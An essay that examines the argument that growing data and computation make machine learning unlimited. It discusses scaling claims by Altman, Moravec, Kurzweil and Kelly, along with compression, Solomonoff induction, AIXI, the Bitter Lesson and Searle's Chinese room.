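# Computing, intelligence and Moore's law: do more data and computation mean that machine learning has no limit?

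## The argument from data and computation to unlimited machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people do not write out the rules for a task. They write a program that adjusts itself to examples until it performs the task well. Such programs need data to learn from and computing power to learn with, and for decades both have grown exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor year after year. Some people draw a sweeping conclusion from that growth:

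1. Intelligence is nothing over and above data and computation (the identity premise).
2. The supply of data and computation can keep growing without limit (the growth premise).
3. More data and computation always yield more intelligence, with no ceiling (the conversion premise).
4. So machine learning has no limit.

People who argue this way tend to state the identity and growth premises and leave out the conversion premise, which can look redundant if intelligence simply is data and computation. The argument still needs it. A novel is nothing more than words, but the longer of two novels is not necessarily better. Similarly, data centres could keep doubling in size for ever while the systems inside them stopped improving, and the identity and growth premises would both still be true.

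### Computation, data and training

A computation turns an input into an output by fixed mechanical steps, as in long division. A function is computable if some finite list of such steps gives the right output for every input in finite time. Alan Turing defined this precisely in 1936 using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and he proved that one such machine, called universal, can simulate all the others. Ordinary computers are also universal, except that their memory is finite. So if whatever a brain does is computable, a big enough computer could in principle do it too, which is much of the appeal of the identity premise.

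Engineers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and call the amount of it "compute". They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model is a very large formula that takes in a run of tokens and gives out a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training starts with parameters set at random. The training program runs the model on real text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The error has a name, the loss, and an exact definition:

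$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, the same as if it chose among four equally likely options each time. If the probability is 1/2, the loss drops to about 0.69. Pretraining is the long first stage, which trains the model only to lower this loss on a huge body of text. Later stages train it towards goals such as solving mathematics problems.

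The formula has no term for intelligence, so the conversion premise combines two claims, that more compute lowers loss and that lower loss leads to more intelligence. Loss is easy to measure, but authors set different thresholds for general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means ability across the full range of human cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls AGI a weakly defined term and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields.

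### What the conversion premise requires

Altman also states the conversion premise most plainly. *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) says that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into it. Altman mainly means the data, the compute spent on training, and the computation a finished model uses while working on a problem (test-time compute). In symbols, $I = k \log R$. Each equal step in intelligence therefore requires multiplying resources by the same factor. If going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP raises intelligence by one step, the next step requires $10^{26}$. If resources grow tenfold a year, which is exponential growth, intelligence rises linearly, by one step a year, and it can keep rising because a logarithm grows slowly but has no upper bound.

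Intelligence could instead follow the curve $I = I_{max}(1 - R^{-a})$, where $R$ is counted in multiples of some starting amount and $a$ is a small positive number. Every addition of resources would still bring some gain, but intelligence would never reach $I_{max}$, so endless gains do not imply that there is no ceiling. For small $a$, $R^{-a}$ is close to $1 - a \ln R$, which makes the early part of this capped curve almost exactly logarithmic. A long record of gains therefore fits both the logarithmic curve and the capped one, and Altman is extrapolating when he goes from scaling over many orders of magnitude to gains from "arbitrary amounts of money".

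In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) separate the question of how much compute there will be from the question of how compute will translate into capability. They consider the first easier to answer, since compute has grown steadily for a decade or longer, and call the second hard to answer. They think continued exponential growth in compute, adjusted for better algorithms, could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

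### Needed, enough, or the same thing

The claim that computation is connected with intelligence may mean that the two are identical, that computation is necessary for intelligence, that it is sufficient, or only that they rise together. A child's growth shows how these claims differ. Food is necessary, because a child who gets none does not grow. In a healthy child it is also more or less sufficient, since nobody has to do anything else to make the child grow. But it is sufficient only in the right system, and a doll would not grow however much food it was given. Height and food supply tend to rise together, so someone who knew nothing about digestion could use the correlation to make decent forecasts. Still, the child is not identical to food, because the body arranges the matter differently, even though most of that matter arrived as food. A family can also buy more food every year, but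 the child stops growing in the late teens. Measurement is needed to find out whether machines reach a similar limit.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued that machine intelligence requires enough computing power. He compared the computers of the day with animal nervous systems, found them about a million times too weak, and blamed the gap for the field's disappointing progress. He then leaned towards the view that enough power would also be sufficient, writing by analogy with aircraft, "With enough power anything will fly." Ample power would let researchers build clumsy programs, compare them by experiment and use them to help improve the next ones, while researchers without it had to look for efficient methods that might not exist.

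His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, accepted neither claim. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would give human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, though he granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. In the fifty years since, nobody has come near human level on a 1976 computer, which supports that concession more than the rest of his case against necessity. His doubt about sufficiency is harder to fault, because methods changed along with the machines.

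Two decades later, Moravec made a more modest claim. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. This is a correlation, and the economist Robin Hanson challenged him on that point in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Hanson asked whether, if the median researcher's computer sets the pace, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up progress. Presumably it would not, probably because the fired researchers had been contributing ideas.

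Moravec's observation still has supporters. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything". He says he came to accept it in early 2021, when a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat the specialised computer-vision designs he had spent months on. With much larger computing clusters on the way, he expects no plateau. His forecast is fair if the correlation holds, but the correlation alone is no reason to expect it to continue.

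The best-known case for data is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by three researchers at Google (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They argued that problems involving people, such as understanding language, have not yielded to neat formulas like those of physics, so it is better to accept that these problems are messy and learn from very large amounts of data. Their advice applies only to tasks that people already perform and that leave plenty of data behind. They recommended a method for one family of problems, which implies no view on what lies beyond the data that people leave.

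Even the most committed believers in scale rarely hold the identity premise in its strict form. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that he had not changed his mind. Only three of the seven entries on his list of what matters are amounts: raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training. The other four cover the quality and breadth of the data, a training objective that keeps working at scale, and two ways of keeping the arithmetic stable. Amodei's hypothesis is that the amounts are sufficient only in the right system. Critics such as Nadin (2018), who describes computation in *Machine intelligence* as "closed to meaning", reject even this weaker claim.

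### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The growth premise owes most to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that computing keeps growing exponentially because a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. He accepts the objection that exponential growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in a new country run out of grass, but only for individual technologies. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. He expects the same of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By his count, chips were the fifth technology to carry the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

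Why should a successor always turn up? Kurzweil's answer is feedback, since people design computers with the help of computers. Write $V$ for the computing power that a unit of money buys and $W$ for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, $V = c_1 W$, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, $dW/dt = c_2 V$. Putting the two together gives

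$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

which is exponential growth. If spending on computation also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and Kurzweil calls the result a double exponential. (The closed formula that he prints for this case is a slip, as it simplifies to an exponent in $t^2$. His equations do give the double exponential.)

Kurzweil's argument depends on the assumption that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. He considers this conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But if easy discoveries come first, computing power might rise only with the square root of knowledge. With constant spending, the same equations would then make knowledge grow as the square of time and computing power grow linearly. Each would still increase the other, but neither would grow exponentially. Kurzweil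 fitted his curve to 49 twentieth-century machines, and a good fit to those cannot establish which assumption will hold in the next century.

Kurzweil is also more careful than many who cite him. He calls the resources behind the growth only "relatively unbounded" and expects the physical limits of matter and energy to become an issue within a couple of centuries. He considers brain-level hardware necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, and expects the missing software to come largely from copying the design of the human brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, finds the software step weak. He argues that software will develop fast but never compares its pace with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time.

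### Four meanings of "no limit"

In its weakest sense, "no limit" means that nobody knows of a limit. Altman used this sense in another 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that we do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go. Not knowing of a limit does not rule out one that we will soon reach.

A stronger claim is that machine intelligence is not limited to the human level. Kurzweil holds that a machine that reaches that level will necessarily go far beyond it, since machines can copy a skill in seconds while people must learn it afresh. The best-known dissent is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* by Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly lists five assumptions that he finds unsupported by evidence: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that people will give it a general-purpose intelligence like their own, that human intelligence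 can exist in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. On the fourth, he asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not the limit.

There is some evidence now. Kelly accepted that machines beat people in particular dimensions, such as arithmetic, but argued that no single machine would beat them in every dimension. The dimensions in which machines win have since become much less narrow. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Kelly's complaint that no measure of AI output was growing exponentially is also out of date. The evaluation group METR measures how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Albanie reports that the best figure rose from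 about five minutes in early 2024 to nearly five hours in late 2025. On the other hand, when Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential intelligence, Kurzweil answered that AI advances one level at a time, and that each level needs exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Altman described the same logarithmic relationship eight years later, and Kelly was right to notice that it implies exponential growth in effort more than in intelligence.

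The argument's conclusion needs a third sense of "no limit", unbounded improvement, in which enough data and compute will exceed any given level of intelligence. Kelly objects that science knows of no other physical dimension that is infinite, so intelligence is probably finite too. He may be right, but his objection doesn't show where the limit is, and a limit a million times beyond human ability would trouble few of the people he is arguing against. Whether improvement is bounded also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, then 99, then 99.9, its score can never pass 100 per cent, but the number of nines can rise for ever. Kelly's deeper point is that intelligence has many dimensions and no agreed unit, and without a unit "unbounded" has no definite meaning.

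In the most ambitious sense, "no limit" means the ability to solve every problem, and unbounded improvement would not be enough for that. A machine that lists the even numbers in order can extend its list forever without reaching seven. Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and gives ageing as a counterexample. He argues that no one can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because much of the data does not exist yet, and the experiments that would produce it run at the speed of a cell's metabolism.

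## The case for treating intelligence as computation over data

The case for treating intelligence as computation over data usually starts with the human brain, the only undisputed example of general intelligence. If the brain works by computing, then its processing of signals from the eyes and ears is computation over data, and intelligence requires nothing else.

### The computational theory of mind

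The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, its defenders claim that thinking consists of computational steps that could be described abstractly, as a table of rules describes a Turing machine. They need not claim that anyone could program a mind the way people program a laptop. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who brought the theory into philosophy in 1967, argued that a human and an imaginary silicon-based Martian could share a mental state, because mental states depend on the pattern of organisation and not the material.

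Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, counts the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language as part of the support for the theory. That success is better evidence that computation can do these tasks than that brains do them by computing. A pocket calculator can multiply, for example, but it reveals little about how a child does it. This distinction hardly matters to the identity premise, because a machine that did everything intelligent people do, by computation alone, would support the premise even if brains worked differently.

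Another argument starts from physics and needs no theory of thinking. A universal machine can simulate any physical process, a brain is a physical process, and so a universal machine can simulate a brain. People often cite the Church–Turing thesis for the first premise, but in the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing claimed only that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) treats extensions of the thesis to physics and cognitive science as modern reimaginings. The physicist David Deutsch made the broader proposal that a universal machine can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system".

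Nobody has proved Deutsch's principle, but no known physics contradicts it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that a Turing machine could simulate every law of standard physics to any desired precision. Simulating some systems takes a great deal of computation because of quantum mechanics and chaos, but it is not impossible. Genewein and colleagues call the principle a widely accepted conjecture and mention one well-known dissenter, Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics.

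*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) separates the claim that Turing machines can compute anything a physical system can from the claim that they can do so efficiently. Most experts conjecture that the second claim is false, because quantum systems seem to compute some things quickly that ordinary computers can compute only slowly.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the argument from physics, partly because an exact simulation of a brain would require too much storage. The simulation would have to start from the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. If each particle had only two possible states, writing down the joint state could take $2^{10^{26}}$ numbers, more than any conceivable computer could store.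 This rules out exact simulation, but intelligence can hardly depend on the exact state, since drinking a cup of coffee disturbs an enormous number of those particles without taking away a person's ability to do algebra. The same work objects that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment. That is true, but no human brain predicts its environment in that sense either.

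One philosophical objection is that simulating thinking may not produce thinking, just as simulating the weather does not produce rain. Whether this objection holds probably depends on what the process produces. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but a simulated accountant produces real sums that anyone can use. Intelligence, if it means solving problems, seems more like accounting than digestion. The same may not be true of consciousness, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats it as separate from intelligence in principle. The paper traces much of the disagreement about conscious machines to a disagreement about how detailed a description of the system one has to match.

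The argument from physics has a more serious weakness as support for unlimited machine learning. It applies to kidneys and thunderstorms as much as to brains, so it does not identify anything special about intelligence. It also shows only that some program would be as intelligent as a person, not that anyone can find that program by training on data. Evolution shaped the adult brain, as did everything the person has seen and heard.

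### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Compression theory provides one link between data and intelligence. Suppose that two people have identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, sending that token ideally takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits, because $1024 = 2^{10}$.

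Arithmetic coding gets very close to this ideal. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. The sender keeps the slice of the actual next token, divides that slice in the same way for the token after it, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/1024 and 1/4 leave a slice that is 1/8192 wide, or $2^{-13}$, and it takes about 13 bits to specify a number inside it. The receiver runs the same model, checks which slice the number falls into at each stage, and recovers the text exactly.

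The pretraining loss is the average code length per token, measured with natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits, so a loss of 1.39 is 2 bits per token. Delétang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. They also found that models trained mainly on text compressed other kinds of data better than compressors designed for those kinds, not counting the size of the model.

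Predicting text is connected to intelligence because many abilities improve the predictions. Suppose a text contains "4,817 plus 2,966 is", followed by the answer. A predictor that can work out only that the answer has four digits must spread its probability over 9,000 numbers, so encoding the answer takes about 13 bits. With a predictor that can add, it takes almost none. Knowledge of grammar, geography and the motives of characters in novels saves bits in the same way, so optimizing a predictor to compress a broad enough body of text pushes it to acquire many abilities.

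In a small experiment in *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed three texts with two ordinary compression programs, gzip and zstd, and with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models. Two of the texts, a sample of news articles and a papal encyclical, appeared about a year after the models' release, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The third was James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, written largely in a language Joyce invented. The figures are in bits per byte of text, and uncompressed text takes 8.

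| Compressor | News, 2026 | Encyclical, 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

A byte of English text is roughly one character. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and that people could reach about 1. Even the smallest of these models beats the human figure on ordinary prose, though the texts differ and the human figure is rough.

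The receiver also needs the model to decompress the text, so the model's size has to be counted. Otherwise a compressor could produce tiny files by storing the text inside itself. At one byte per parameter, the smallest Qwen3 takes up 600 megabytes, and Greene calculates that including it raises the compressed size of the one-megabyte news sample from 0.8 to about 4,800 bits per byte. The model would start to beat zstd only at about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text, because its fixed size would then add little to each byte.

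The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the trained parameters by training identical models in step as the file goes through. *tufazip* (He, 2026) used this method, starting from a small pretrained model, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105 million, including the decoder. That is about 0.84 bits per byte and earned second place in a long-running compression contest. The result is impressive, but nobody would call a program that learned to predict one encyclopedia a general intelligence.

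Across language models, however, compression is closely connected with ability. Huang and colleagues found in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) that benchmark scores rise almost linearly as compression of outside text improves. These models resemble one another in design and training, so the correlation may not extend to other kinds of systems. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It proves that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a particular type, called monotone. Although a good predictor is easy to turn into a compressor, the paper notes that the predictors researchers have so far built from ordinary compressors have performed poorly compared with large language models.

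### Solomonoff induction

Could a predictor with unlimited computing power learn anything at all? Ray Solomonoff worked out an answer in the 1960s. His predictor considers every program that a universal machine $U$ could run, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. It throws out the programs whose output contradicts the data so far, and lets the others vote on what comes next. For a sequence of bits $x$,

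$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad P(\text{next bit is } 1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1. The weights express Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate the rule with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious continuation is 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for $k = 1$ to 4, and then gives 58. If the program for that formula is 30 bits longer than the program for "add 2", Solomonoff's predictor gives it about a billionth of the weight.

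A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program generates the sequence without any randomness, this method is guaranteed to make a limited number of wrong predictions, at most a fixed multiple of that complexity, however long the sequence goes on. The predictor does not need to know beforehand what sort of pattern to look for. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) adds that the ideal predictor is also the best possible compressor, and that the length of its code is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data.

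No computer can run the predictor, because calculating the sum would require knowing what every program will eventually print, and no general method can determine that.

Genewein and colleagues think that pretraining a language model on internet-scale data can be seen as a practical approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, and that the approximation improves with scale. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is too weak a test, because any decent predictor exploits statistical regularities, whereas Solomonoff's method looks for the program behind the data. For example, a purely statistical compressor finds no pattern in the digits of pi, so it needs about 3.3 bits for each digit, or 3.3 million bits for a million digits, but a short program can print them all. The objection does not prove that language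 models never find such programs, but it does mean that a low loss is not enough to show that they have.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, and intelligent beings also act. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

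$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward, possibly with an element of chance.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a Turing machine can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
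- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description on some chosen universal machine, the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024, and one of 20 bits about a millionth.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the universal intelligence of the agent.

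An environment can be any task with a score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, always guessing one is right half the time. A more intelligent agent would notice if the coins were not fair and change its guess. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on their measure because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and a fairly complex one. Even a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

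The formula fits the identity premise well because it treats an agent as a rule for turning past data into the next action and every world as a computation. Nothing in the sum depends on what the agent is made of or whether it understands anything. Legg and Hutter accept that a huge table of ready-made answers would therefore count as intelligent if it scored well. François Chollet's rival definition, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, is meant to avoid this result. But a definition cannot prove the premise, because someone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding can reply that the formula measures something else.

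An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in a single environment, $\xi$, made by mixing all the environments in $E$ in proportion to their weights. The most intelligent agent is therefore the one with the highest expected reward in $\xi$. Hutter had already defined this agent and named it AIXI. Before each action, AIXI weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, as Solomonoff's predictor does. It then considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because this calculation already includes the reward an experiment is likely to bring later.

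In this theory, intelligence has a limit. No agent can score higher than AIXI, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI's score is always below 1. One reason is that the computable environments include one that never gives any reward, whatever the agent does. No computer can run AIXI either, because it relies on the same incomputable sum as Solomonoff's predictor.

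Computable agents can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes, however, and the proof gives an idea of the price. Leike and Hutter count later rewards for less than earlier ones. An agent that copies AIXI from a stored table for the first $k$ steps, and then does anything at all, therefore loses very little. Suppose that each step counts 5 per cent less than the one before, and that the environment has two possible responses at each step. The agent then falls short of AIXI by at most $0.95^k$, and its table needs about $2^k$ entries. Halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 14 more steps, which makes the table some 16,000 times bigger. If $R$ is the number of entries, the bound on the shortfall is about $R^{-0.074}$, which has the same form as the shortfall in the earlier capped curve, $I_{max}(1 - R^{-a})$. (In practice nobody could fill in the table, because that would require running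 AIXI.)

Better approximations exist, including some that are guaranteed to improve with more computation. But Genewein and colleagues concede that the brute-force versions would need very rapid growth in compute to produce linear gains in intelligence. So even the definition of intelligence most favorable to the identity premise implies a theoretical ceiling, and the compute needed for further gains rises steeply in practice.

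The limit may still be very far above human intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and thought people might do no better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. Genewein and colleagues reason that if pretraining approximates universal prediction, adding planning and search approximates the rest of AIXI. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking present methods well beyond the human level. However, they call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and point out that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

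#### Two objections to the measure

The choice of reference machine matters little for compression but can matter a great deal for AIXI. Switching machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because a program that lets one machine imitate another has a fixed length. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed machines on which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some arbitrary behaviour leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the behaviour yields at least a little reward, AIXI sticks to it and never learns that this is false. If the behaviour is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest wrongly, AIXI does the same and is right less often than random guessing.

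The intelligence scores have the same problem. Depending on the reference machine, AIXI can score close to zero, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They admit that the machines in their proofs are contrived. A sensible choice of machine would presumably rule these out, but nobody has yet managed to define "sensible". One could require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but the choice of standard machine would still be arbitrary.

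The other objection is that the formula averages over all computable worlds when we live in only one. Its weights favour simple worlds, so an agent could earn most of the available score from short abstract games and still be hopeless at medicine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with decisions such as choosing treatments from incomplete data, endorses the emphasis on performing well in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This seems fair, since nothing guarantees that the problems people care about have simple answers. Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the formula to worlds of human interest, but that this would require strong extra assumptions and lose many of AIXI's guarantees. They also suggest a practical remedy for an unsuitable reference machine: training on as much data from interesting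 sources as possible. But the theory was supposed to explain what makes an agent intelligent in general, and with this remedy much of the explanation depends on which data people choose.

Measurement can't easily settle these disputes either. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

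### Search and "The Bitter Lesson"

The rest of the case comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviews seventy years of research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes their approach. He thinks the underlying reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

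Sutton's leading example is chess. The program that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton singles out search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation.

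The conversion premise takes this argument one step further. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If intelligence is mostly search, then more compute allows more search and so produces more intelligence. Sutton does not go this far. He finds that methods that can use more computation outperform those that can't, which does not imply that computation is all a method needs.

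Genewein and colleagues set out the inference and then reject its simple form. In their view, naively giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, chess included, and breakthroughs come from making search more efficient. The arithmetic of chess supports them. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead $d$ half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) means examining about $35^d$ positions. With a budget of $C$ positions, the depth is

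$$d = \frac{\ln C}{\ln 35}$$

With about 35 legal moves per position in chess, searching four half-moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions. A computer a thousand times faster can search about two half-moves further in the same time ($\ln 1000 / \ln 35 \approx 1.9$), which extends the search from four half-moves to about six.

A program can search deeper by pruning. Once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. If it always looks at the best moves first, it examines only about $35^{d/2}$ positions. The same thousandfold increase then adds about four half-moves of depth, though depth still grows only with the logarithm of compute.

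Suppose the program has good enough judgement to consider only the five most promising moves in each position. With 1.5 million positions, it can look almost nine half-moves ahead instead of four. Exhaustive search would need nearly 30 million times more compute to reach that depth. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of judgement, because a program that ignores 30 moves out of 35 will sometimes ignore the right one, but buying more hardware could not plausibly provide the same benefit.

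Sutton has a good explanation of where this judgement comes from. The Go programs learned theirs by playing against themselves, which took a large amount of computation. Using compute to learn what to search can therefore achieve far more than using it to search everything, and the logarithm in the chess formula is not a general law about intelligence. But there is no comparable formula for how much judgement a given amount of learning will produce.

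Chess also makes search unusually easy. A reader reviewing *The Bitter Lesson* on the forum LessWrong wrote that search makes sense only when there is a space to search. The rules of chess define that space by specifying every legal move, and they determine for certain who has won, which lets a program learn from millions of games against itself. A biologist looking for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease has no such list of options and has to wait for the slow experiments that Kelly described.

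## The case that intelligence is more than data and computation

Critics of the identity premise have suggested that intelligence might require more than data and computation, such as a grasp of meaning, the right internal organisation, or kinds of inference that no amount of training supplies. Some of these requirements would limit what machines can do, while others would only affect whether people should call them intelligent. The latter wouldn't count against the view that machine learning has no limit, since a machine could cure diseases without deserving to be called intelligent.

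### The Chinese room

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to some AI researchers' claim that programs that could answer questions about short stories literally understood them. In one story, a man gets a badly burned hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so, because its programmers have given it general information about restaurants.

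Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. Following the rules, he identifies the symbols purely by their shapes and hands back other symbols in response. He does not know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions, or that he is giving them answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand any Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

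The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes. Searle accepts that a machine could think, since he regards the brain as a machine. He thinks that anything with the same causal powers as the brain could think too, but denies that a program provides those powers.

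According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, who had doubted Moravec's claims about raw power, was not persuaded. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980), he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese. McCarthy argues that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

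This does expose a gap in the argument, because a process that a person carries out can have abilities that the person lacks. Suppose the rules were for playing chess, with every position coded as a string of numbers. The man might beat a grandmaster without realising that he was playing a game, and it would be odd to say that nothing there could play chess. Searle can reply that understanding is different, because the part of the man that handles English includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese includes only rules for matching squiggles. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, since the man's ignorance does not settle what the process understands.

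The outcome of this dispute matters very little to whether machine learning has a limit, because the story assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the people outside asked how to treat Alzheimer's disease and the rules were good enough, the answer would describe an effective treatment, and patients would get better whether or not anything in the room understood why.

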